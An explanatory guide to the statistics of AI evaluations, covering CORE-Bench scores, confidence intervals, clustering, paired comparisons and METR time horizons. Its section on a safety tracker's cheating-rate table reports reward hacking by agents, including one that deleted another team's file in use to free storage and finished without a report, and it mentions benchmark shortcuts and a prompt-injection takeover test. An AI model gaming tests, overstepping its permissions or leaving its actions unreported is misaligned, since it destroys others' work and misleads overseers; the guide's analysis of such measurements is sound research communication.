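# How to Read AI Evaluation Results: The Statistics That Policymakers, Executives and Journalists Need

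## How an AI evaluation produces a number

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system under stated conditions. The tester gives the system a set of tasks, scores each result by a fixed rule, and reports one or more numbers, usually the percentage of tasks the system got right. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that different people can use to test different models.

Such a percentage depends on the model and on decisions by the people who ran the test. One score from late 2025 changed by more than fifty points as those decisions varied, so it is a useful example to follow from start to finish.

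### One score, from the tasks to the headline

In late November 2025, a team at Princeton University reported that Claude Opus 4.5, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, had scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard. This benchmark tests whether an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take many steps) can rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and reproduce the paper's results. About a week later, the team reported a score of 95% for the same model in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

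Evaluators first choose the tasks. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel and colleagues, 2024) started from 5,090 packages of code and data on the website CodeOcean and filtered them down to 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. The Hard test uses 45 of them. The builders kept only papers whose results they could reproduce themselves, and only code that ran in under 45 minutes. Both filters probably make the tasks easier than reproducing a paper picked at random. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can also raise a score, because the model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* (Manheim) points out that the training data of newer models often includes tests used on older ones.

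The next factor is the model, but its name alone doesn't determine the score. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has four entries for Opus 4.5 besides the one that made the news, and they range from 31% to 42%. For openly downloadable models, the score can also depend on which company hosts the model. The research group Epoch AI ran several of these models through different hosts, and its *Why benchmarking is hard* reports score differences for every model tested. In one case, the setting for how hard the model should "think" never reached the host, so the low, medium and high versions all performed the same.

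The largest jump came from changing the scaffold, which is the software, tools and instructions through which a model attempts a task. The Princeton team had used its own standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. When Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, replaced it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the score rose from 42% to 78%. Which scaffold works better depends on the model, since the older Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 42% with Claude Code. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and what the model can do, which in this case was at least 36 points.

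Limits on a run, such as time, belong to the same stage. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a later model, Opus 4.6, diagnosed and fixed a bug and computed the right answer. The run counted as a failure because the 45-minute limit expired before the software had collected that answer.

The evaluator then has to decide how many attempts to allow and what counts as success across them. Almost every entry on the CORE-Bench leaderboard rests on a single run, although the same agent can pass a task one day and fail it the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its tries. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, and its chance of succeeding at least once in three tries is about 98%. All three figures accurately describe the same agent, but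 a customer-service department would want the 42% figure because it needs the agent to succeed every time, while a mathematician who needs only one success would want the 98% figure.

Corrections to the grading added the last 17 points. Some of the automatic checks were too strict. Anthropic cites one that expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 as wrong. The Princeton team reviewed the problem cases by hand, regraded eight tasks as correct, and dropped one task because a dataset it needed was no longer online. Dropping a task changes the denominator, which is the total number of tasks used to calculate the percentage. The published counts don't quite match. Opus 4.5 had passed 35 of 45 tasks, so eight more would make 43, but the leaderboard's 95.5% fits 42 of 44.

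Those corrections all raised the score. Six months later, Nadgir and colleagues found faults that had inflated it. Twenty of the original tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file left among the paper's code. Weak agents had never got far enough to exploit them. The researchers repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added new ones, which produced a corrected set of 39.

Each task counts as one or zero, and the score is the mean. This average doesn't show which tasks the agent solved. On the corrected set, Opus 4.5 scored 82% with each of two scaffolds, yet the two disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Someone who needs a particular kind of paper rerun could get quite different results from two agents with the same score.

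Finally, a headline can suggest more than the result shows. It is fair to call a benchmark "solved" when only two failures remain, but readers may take the word to mean that AI can reproduce scientific work in general, and the Princeton post warns that real attempts may be harder. Retellings can also change which cause gets the credit. Anthropic's account of the rise from 42% to 95% focuses on the grading faults and mentions the scaffold only briefly at the end, though the scaffold accounts for about two thirds of the rise.

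### The margin around a single score

Suppose nobody made a mistake at any of these stages. The score would still be uncertain, because the tasks are only some of the tasks that the testers could have chosen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. What one wants to know is the score on the whole pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and that one. For a pass rate *p* on *n* separate questions, it is

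standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

If a model gets 80% on 500 questions, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Dividing by 500 gives 0.00032, and the square root of that is about 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. If the study were repeated many times, intervals built this way would contain the true value about 95% of the time. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. With only 45 tasks, a score of 42% has a margin of about 14 points either way.

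The formula has two weak spots. It assumes that the questions are independent, and they often come in families. The mathematics benchmark MGSM has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems in ten languages each, and a model that fails a problem in French will tend to fail it in German. This is clustering, and when Miller allowed for it the standard error on MGSM nearly doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. (Running the same question many times does not create new questions either. It smooths out the model's own variability and leaves the luck of the draw where it was.)

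The formula is also unreliable near the ends of the scale. For an agent that passes 39 tasks out of 39, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the score has no uncertainty. Nadgir and colleagues instead use a calculation called the Wilson interval, which gives a range of 91% to 100% for that perfect score.

All of this concerns a single score. Comparing two models needs a further step, because the gap between their scores may not be statistically significant. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not.

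### Four questions about any score

A margin of error measures only precision. The history of Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench shows how little that can tell you about a score. The table applies the Wilson method to all five scores. The last two rows come from Nadgir and colleagues, who used different reasoning settings as well as different scaffolds for the two scores.

| Tasks | Scaffold | Grading | Score | 95% interval |
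|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 45 | CORE-Agent | Automatic | 42% | 29–57% |
| Original 45 | Claude Code | Automatic | 78% | 64–87% |
| Original, one dropped | Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 95% | 85–99% |
| Corrected 39 | CORE-Agent | Corrected | 82% | 67–91% |
| Corrected 39 | Claude Code | Corrected | 90% | 76–96% |

Every later score falls outside the range of 29% to 57% that a careful reader would have inferred from the first result. The statistics were correct, but they described only how Opus 4.5 would do on more papers of the same kind, with the same scaffold and grader, and those conditions changed.

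It helps to ask four separate questions about a result: how precise the number is, whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure, whether it drew out what the model can do, and whether the result applies to the reader's own situation. A confidence interval helps answer only the first.

The second question is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or tendency it is said to measure. If an agent can pass a task by finding the answer in a leftover file, the task measures searching, whatever its label. Adding more tasks of that sort would narrow the interval around the score, but the score would still measure the wrong thing. The third question is elicitation, or how well the test set-up draws out what the model can do. Poor elicitation mostly lowers scores, so a low score may mean an incapable model or a poor set-up, and readers cannot tell which from the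 score alone.

The fourth question depends on who is asking. *Benchmarks 101*, a 2025 primer for journalists, policymakers and the general public from Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, includes a medical example. Many AI models for dermatology score highly on a standard collection of skin images. When researchers tested popular models on a second benchmark that separated the results by skin tone, the models performed significantly worse on darker skin. A clinic whose patients mostly have dark skin could not have relied on the first score, however precise it was.

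A base rate is how common something is in the population to which someone applies a result. On CORE-Bench, the base rate of reproducible papers is 100% by design. Among published papers it is far lower. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) cites failure rates above 50% in some fields, even where the original code and data are available. A journal editor who wants an agent to catch papers that do not reproduce learns almost nothing from CORE-Bench about how well it would do so, because the test contains no such papers.

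Sometimes only a different kind of study can solve the problem. Nadgir and colleagues had five people reproduce results from 20 papers, using an AI agent for some papers and not for others, in random order. The work took 2.11 times as long without the agent. All five participants co-wrote the paper, so this is thin evidence about researchers in general, but unlike the 95%, it does measure how useful an agent is to a person at work.

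### GPQA: from multiple choice to "reasoning"

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *GPQA*, found that people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% after spending more than half an hour per question with access to the web. Guessing would give 25%.

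Salaudeen and colleagues assess three claims that someone might base on a high GPQA score. The score mostly supports the claim that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences generally needs more evidence, for instance from medicine and engineering, and from questions without four options to pick from. The claim that it has general reasoning ability is largely unsupported, since GPQA contains no logic puzzles, philosophy or anything else from outside science. The researchers call their scoring subjective, and another panel might judge the second claim differently. A model with a high score may well have general reasoning ability, but other tests would be needed to show it.

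*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) also warns against the reverse mistake of rejecting a result because it doesn't prove the broadest claim. The result may still be good evidence for a narrower one.

Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, no longer runs GPQA on new models. Its *GPQA Diamond* page showed a top score of 95.45% in September 2026. That score can't be compared directly with the experts' 65%, because the two cover different sets of questions. The experts' 65% is for all 448 questions, while Vals AI uses the "Diamond" subset of 198. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that a question entered that subset only if both of the experts who checked it had answered correctly. Those experts' score on Diamond is therefore 100% by definition. The models may still be better than a typical PhD, but the 30-point gap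 cannot show by how much.

### Who relies on these numbers

For policymakers, the clearest case is the European Union's AI Act. Its Article 51 lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and developers of such models take on many more obligations. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that if the benchmarks miss what makes a model dangerous, the classification could give false reassurance about some models and needlessly burden safe ones. This example shows that evaluations are used where the stakes are high, but not that anyone has misread one.

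Executives use evaluations to decide which model to buy or build on. Anthropic describes how Qodo, a start-up that sells code review, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests gave the model one attempt at each coding problem, so they missed its gains on longer, more complex work. The company then built a new evaluation around agents and got a clearer picture. Anthropic sells Opus 4.5, so the story favors its product, but it is common for a test's design to make a model look weaker than it is.

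Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with one model on GPQA Diamond and got averages between 74% and 80%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported that the results varied in this range "depending on configuration", but the experiment detected no effect of the settings. Epoch AI wrote that the differences were not statistically significant on 198 questions, and that scores moved about as much when the settings stayed the same. By the formula above, a single score of 77% on 198 questions has a margin of about 6 points either way, as large as the whole spread.

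Nobody appears to have counted how often such errors occur. Salaudeen and colleagues call overgeneralised claims "common" but give no figure. The Aspen Digital primer sorts failures into bad data, flawed design and misinterpreted results, and illustrates each with a case. Its example of misinterpretation is that strong early benchmark results in radiology may have discouraged people from entering the profession, which is now short of staff. Manheim worries at least as much about people who ignore evaluations altogether, but gives no count of them either. The evidence on misreading is therefore a collection of cases, most of which came to light because somebody noticed a mistake, so it can't be used to estimate how often policymakers, executives or journalists get a number wrong.

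## A cheating-rate table: which differences between models are real

On 1 December 2026 the AI testing company Gray Swan published a table of cheating rates for twenty models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Within days, news sites in several countries had turned the table into a ranking. The rates run from 0.8% to 62.8%, so some differences between models are large, but others are so small that they could be due to chance.

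The test measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios, with repeated runs. The published figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. These are five of the twenty results:

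| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, the 25 scenarios sit in 11 environments, and each variant of a scenario was run five times, so the total number of runs depends on how many variants there were. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Fable's 4.1% is not, so some scenarios probably have more than one variant. Faisal gives one interval, from 1.2% to 7.8%, for Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model that scored 4.1%.

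The same article mistakenly describes the rates as shares of scenarios, with Astra cheating "in just 0.8% of scenarios". They are shares of runs, since 0.8% of 25 scenarios would be a fifth of one scenario. The difference matters because the number of runs and the number of scenarios have very different implications for how far to trust the score.

### One scenario can be worth four points

Each of the 25 scenarios contributes up to four percentage points to the final score. Astra would score 0.8% if it cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the others. Fable would score about 4.1% if it cheated every time in a single scenario and almost never in the other 24.

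These patterns are invented, and many others fit the same scores, but they show how little it might take to produce the gap. If one scenario accounts for nearly all of the difference, a test with another scenario in its place might have shown no difference. The scores of 0.8% for Astra and 4.1% for Fable are therefore not enough to show that Fable generally cheats five times as often, though readers will naturally conclude that it does.

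Running the same 25 scenarios more often would not help with this. If a model always cheats when it finds the grading script in an open folder, the tester learns almost nothing new from the fortieth run of that scenario. Forty separate scenarios would show how the model behaves in forty different situations. Repeated runs of one scenario are clustered, as are the translations of each mathematics question in MGSM.

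Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If there are *m* runs per scenario, and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many separate scenarios, run once each, would be equally informative. When *r* is 0, runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, so every run counts in full. When *r* is 1, a model either always cheats in a scenario or never does, so all the runs of that scenario count as one.

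Suppose each of the 25 scenarios is run 40 times, for 1,000 runs in total, and the correlation is 0.5. The 40 runs and the 0.5 are illustrative, not figures from Gray Swan. The design effect is then 1 + 39 × 0.5 = 20.5. Dividing 1,000 by 20.5 gives about 49, so the 1,000 runs carry about as much information as one run of each of 49 separate scenarios.

Adding more runs per scenario makes hardly any difference at that point. With 400 runs per scenario, the total rises to 10,000 but the effective number only goes from 49 to 50. Spreading 1,000 runs over 50 scenarios, with 20 runs each, gives an effective number of 95. A tester with a fixed budget therefore learns much more about a model's general behaviour by writing new scenarios than by repeating old ones.

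The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, here by a factor of about 4.5. The next table shows what this means for the gaps between the five models. As a rule of thumb, luck is an unlikely explanation for a gap once it is about two standard errors wide.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard errors, if all 1,000 runs were separate | Standard errors, with 49 effective runs |
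|---|---|---|---|
| Astra and Fable 5.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| Fable 5.2 and Neon | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Astra and Neon | 7.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Neon and Grok 4.7 | 42.9 | 23.9 | 5.3 |
| Astra and Grok 4.7 | 50.1 | 31.2 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.9 | 5.4 | 1.2 |

Treating the runs as independent makes every gap in the table look decisive. Once the calculation allows for clustering, only gaps of more than 40 points remain clear, and even the 11.9-point gap between the two worst models could be due to chance.

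The figure of 49 may be too pessimistic, since nobody has published the correlation. The interval for Opus 5.5 offers a check. If it is a 95% interval, its width of 6.6 points corresponds to a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is what roughly 140 separate runs would give. Suppose that Fable, with the same score, has the same standard error, and that Astra's result also rests on about 140 effective runs. The 3.3-point gap between Fable and Astra then has a margin of about 3.6 points either way. The difference could be anything from slightly below zero to about 7 points, so it still falls just short of the usual standard.

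Few readers want to know only how the models behave in these exact 25 scenarios. For those who do, the repeated runs count, and with a thousand of them the difference between Astra and Fable would probably be real. But a company choosing an agent wants to know whether it will cheat on the company's own work, which is not among the 25 scenarios. For that purpose the scenarios are a small sample. They may be an even smaller sample than they look, because they share 11 environments, and a model that cheats in one scenario may well cheat in another with the same files and tools.

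### Comparing two models on the same questions

Every model faced the same scenarios, and a comparison can use that fact. The calculations so far have instead treated the two models' scores as if they came from unrelated tests.

Take two models that answer the same 500 questions, one getting 80% right and the other 82%. If the scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would combine the two individual standard errors:

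√( 0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 500 ) = 0.0248

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4.9 points, more than twice the gap.

Much of that margin comes from the possibility that one model drew harder questions than the other. When both answer the same questions, this can't happen. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, contributes nothing to the difference between them. Only the questions on which they disagree matter. A paired comparison works from those. If *d* is the share of questions on which the models disagree, *g* is the gap between their scores and *n* is the number of questions, then

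margin = 1.96 × √( (*d* − *g*²) / *n* )

Suppose the models disagree on 50 of the 500 questions. The better model leads by 10 questions, so it must have won 30 of these and lost 20. Then *d* is 0.10 and *g* is 0.02, so the margin is about 2.8 points. The table shows how the margin changes with the number of disagreements when the scores stay at 80% and 82%.

| Questions on which the models disagree | Won and lost by the better model | Margin on the 2-point gap |
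|---|---|---|
| 154 (errors unrelated) | 82 and 72 | 4.9 points |
| 50 | 30 and 20 | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 15 and 5 | 1.7 points |

With 50 disagreements the gap is still within the margin, so the better score may be luck, but with 20 it is outside. The published scores are identical in all three rows, so a reader who has only the two percentages can't tell which row applies. The tester has to publish either the results for each question or the margin on the difference.

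The same method would work on the cheating table, with scenarios in place of questions. An analyst would subtract Astra's cheating rate from Fable's in each scenario and see how much the 25 differences vary. If Fable cheated slightly more often in nearly all of the scenarios, the gap of 3.3 points would be solid. If the whole gap came from one scenario and the models tied in the other 24, the standard error would always equal the average difference. The gap would again be one standard error, but this result wouldn't depend on any assumption about the number of runs or the correlation. Faisal reports that the data are free to download for each model and environment, so anyone can at least check whether the gap comes from one environment or many.

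### Why overlapping intervals do not prove equality

Overlapping confidence intervals don't show that two models are equally good, even when the two scores come from separate tests. Readers who do get confidence intervals often draw that conclusion anyway.

Suppose one model scores 80% on 500 questions and another scores 86% on 500 different ones. Their 95% intervals, 76.5% to 83.5% and 83.0% to 89.0%, overlap, but the difference is still statistically significant because the 6-point gap is larger than its margin of error of 4.6 points. For both models to have the same true score somewhere in the overlap, the first would have to be unlucky by nearly its full margin and the second lucky by nearly its full margin. Both happening together is much less likely than either alone, so the margin on the difference is smaller than the sum of the two separate margins.

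Checking whether intervals overlap is even less reliable when the models answer the same questions. The intervals for the models with 80% and 82% overlap almost completely, but their results differ on only 20 questions, and the better model's lead on those is larger than luck would easily explain.

It is also risky to conclude that Astra cheats less than Opus 5.5 just because Astra's 0.8% lies outside the interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. That interval covers only the uncertainty in Opus 5.5's score, and Astra's score is uncertain too. Two intervals that don't overlap at all are good evidence of a difference, provided that both allow for clustering. Otherwise, one needs the interval for the difference between the scores.

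A margin that includes zero does not show that two models are the same. The difference between Astra and Fable could be zero, but it could also be 7 points. The test therefore doesn't support treating the two as equally safe, or treating one as five times safer.

### Miller's recommendations, and what goes wrong on small benchmarks

Most of the methods above are much older than AI evaluations. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought them together for people who test language models, and much current practice comes from it. Miller recommends printing the standard error next to every score, and calculating it from clusters whenever questions are related. On a test like Gray Swan's, with 25 scenarios and the same number of runs in each, the clustered standard error is the standard deviation of the 25 scenario rates divided by the square root of 25. This calculation doesn't require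 knowing the correlation, which is already reflected in how much the rates vary.

Miller also recommends reducing the luck in individual answers, either by asking the same question several times and averaging the results or by using the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Reducing this luck is the legitimate purpose of repeated runs.

When two models have answered the same questions, Miller advises comparing them question by question. Before running a test, evaluators should work out its statistical power, which is the chance that the test detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. If the two models above truly differ by 2 points and disagree on a tenth of the questions, a 500-question test has a power of only about 29%, so most such tests would miss the difference. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 1,950 questions.

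All of this relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve, more closely as the number of observations grows. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argued that many newer benchmarks are too small for it. They simulated evaluations for which they knew the true value and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. On small benchmarks, the usual intervals were much too narrow and missed the true value far more often than the one time in twenty expected of a 95% interval.

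The problem is easy to see when the cheating rate is low. If a model truly cheats 5% of the time and is tested once on each of 30 separate scenarios, there is a 21% chance that it never cheats during the test. The usual margin of error is then zero, as with the perfect score on CORE-Bench, and the evaluator wrongly reports a cheating rate of 0% with no uncertainty. Across all possible outcomes, the "95%" interval contains the true rate only 78% of the time.

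Bowyer and colleagues propose two replacements for simple pass-or-fail results. One is the Wilson interval, which the previous section used for the CORE-Bench scores. For a measured rate *p* on *n* separate cases, with *z* = 1.96, it is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

The extra terms move the centre of the interval towards 50% and keep its width above zero. For 0 cheating runs out of 30, the interval is 0% to 11.4%.

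The other replacement is a Bayesian interval. The evaluator starts by treating every cheating rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. If the model cheated in 0 of 30 scenarios, the middle 95% of the updated distribution runs from 0.1% to 11.2%. The two methods nearly agree, and by either one, a model with a perfect record on 30 scenarios might still cheat one time in ten. For clustered results and paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues offer Bayesian models that account for how the data are structured, along with free software to run them.

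The drawback of the Bayesian method is that the result depends partly on the starting assumption, especially when there are few data. An evaluator who already knew that cheating rates above 50% are rare would start with an assumption that favors lower rates and end with a lower range. But the assumption is at least visible, and other people can change it and see how the result changes.

How much this dispute matters depends on the size of the test. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the ends of the Wilson interval are only about 0.2 points from those of the usual one, too little to change a decision. The difference matters much more for the cheating table, because its thousand runs come from only 25 independent scenarios, far fewer than a few hundred. If Fable's 4.1% carries as much information as 49 independent runs, the usual formula gives an interval from −1.5% to 9.7%, even though a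 cheating rate can't be negative. Putting 49 into the Wilson formula, a rough method but a better one, gives about 1% to 14%. The standard errors in the table of gaps have the same weakness, so they are reliable enough to tell a gap of 1 standard error from a gap of 7, but not 1.8 from 2.

The published interval for Opus 5.5 extends 2.9 points below its score and 3.7 points above. The usual formula for a single score always gives equal distances, so the interval must come from another method. Other work from 2026 also goes beyond that formula. For example, Nadgir and colleagues gave Wilson intervals for CORE-Bench, and *evalci* tests neighbouring ranks.

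### Ranks are less certain than scores

A model's rank depends on its competitors' scores as well as its own, so luck in any of those scores can change it. Imagine five models, each with a true score of 80%, that each answer 500 different questions. On average, the luckiest will score about 4 points higher than the unluckiest, and a table will rank them from first to fifth even though they are equally good. If one model has a true score of 82% and another 80%, the worse one will still score higher about one time in five.

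A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the models are. GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, had a cheating rate of 1.1%, 0.3 points higher than Astra's. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate was 11.9 points higher than that of Grok 4.7, the next worst model. A ranking could show each gap as a difference of one place.

A better ranking gives each model a range of places. To find a model's range, the evaluator counts how many competitors are reliably better and how many are reliably worse. In the worked example of five models, with 49 effective runs and a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, Astra, Fable and Neon could each rank anywhere from first to third, and Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash could each rank fourth or fifth. With all twenty models, there are 190 pairs to compare. Even if the models were all equal, about nine or ten of those pairs would appear different at a 5% threshold. A full ranking therefore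 needs a stricter threshold, which makes the ranges wider.

Most press coverage gave the rankings without the intervals. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), on the Chinese financial site East Money (东方财富网), reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had performed best, taking the top seven places, and gave the rates without intervals. Faisal led with the same seven places and warned that the intervals were wide, but still concluded that "the pattern is clear."

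The headline in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models as far less likely to cheat. That holds against Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash under any reasonable assumption about the runs, but not against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Fable's cheating rate is 3.9 percentage points lower than Neon's, a difference of 0.8 standard errors in the worked example, or about 1.4 using the interval for Opus 5.5. The word "newest" also matters, because the older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than Neon did.

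Seven places out of seven is somewhat stronger evidence than any single gap, but it is weaker than it may look because the seven results are not independent. The models all ran the same 25 scenarios, and models from one developer probably share training methods and tendencies. If the scenarios happened to suit one OpenAI model, they probably suited OpenAI's other models too.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) has a headline that puts open models last. Open models are those whose files anyone can download and run. In the cheating test, however, the two worst results came from closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the four open models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The headline better fits another test on the same tracker, which measures how often attackers can take over an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads.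 Open models did clearly worse than closed ones on that test, as 东方财富网 reported. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the best results, with the Claude models close behind.

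## METR's time-horizon graph: what the hours mean

Gray Swan reports its results as percentages, but METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, reports its best-known results in hours. Hours are easier to picture than percentages, but readers can misread them just as easily. METR's graph plots the time horizon of each leading AI model against the model's release date. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long human experts need to complete it. The graph appears on METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new models.

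The points on the graph have risen exponentially, and people outside AI research have drawn conclusions from them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the graph helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from US Senator Bernie Sanders and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. METR's staff have cautioned against some of these readings. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, told MIT Technology Review that people are "reading too much into the graph", in a comment quoted by the writer Derek Thompson.

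### How METR turns test results into hours

METR starts with a set of tasks that a program can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 (METR, 2026). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI.

METR calculates the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

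The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours, the curve is

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here log is the natural logarithm and log₂ *t* counts doublings of the task's length. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. To find the horizon for a success rate *q*, one solves for the task length:

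log₂(horizon) = ( *α* − log( *q* / (1 − *q*) ) ) / *β*

At 50% the inner logarithm is zero, which leaves *α*/*β*. Take an invented model with *α* = 1.2 and *β* = 0.6. Then *α*/*β* is 2, and two doublings of one hour make a 50% horizon of 4 hours. For 80%, the inner logarithm is log 4, or 1.39, and the horizon comes out at 48 minutes. The whole curve looks like this:

| Time a human expert needs | Predicted success of the model |
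|---|---|
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 92% |

### The hours are human hours

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human expert four hours. Many people misread it as the time the model can work alone. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the model might finish a four-hour task in an hour or less. An agent that runs overnight may still have a horizon of only a few minutes.

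METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. A long task in METR's sense is one piece of work whose later steps depend on the earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

A model can still fail often on tasks shorter than its horizon, and trusting it with all of them is another common mistake. The invented model above fails nearly a quarter of one-hour tasks. One of the original time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR, warns that some tasks are worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot.

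A buyer who needs a 99% success rate would ask for the 99% horizon. On the invented curve it is about 71 seconds, but METR doesn't publish such figures for real models because its data can't support them. The METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

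Even the 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on long tasks affect its estimates for short ones. If a model gets better at very long tasks and stays the same on short ones, the curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would have helped with only that last third. Users who can tell in advance which tasks the model handles well will get a success rate much higher than 50%, but without that knowledge they have to check all of its work.

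This is the clustering problem from the cheating table again. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if all runs were independent, the repeated runs of one model on one task would all agree in about 60% of cases. The runs actually all agree in 83%. The 228 tasks are also related, since they belong to only 79 families.

The hours also apply only to the kind of task METR tested. When METR repeated the exercise on other kinds of task, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The METR author puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

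### How precise the hours are

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the model from the CORE-Bench example, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping. Its software repeatedly draws a random selection from the tasks, fits the curve again and records the new horizon. The middle 95% of these horizons form the interval.

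The top of this interval is eleven times the bottom, a range from part of a morning to two and a half working days. The METR author admits having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because the models all attempt the same tasks, as in the paired comparisons of the previous section.

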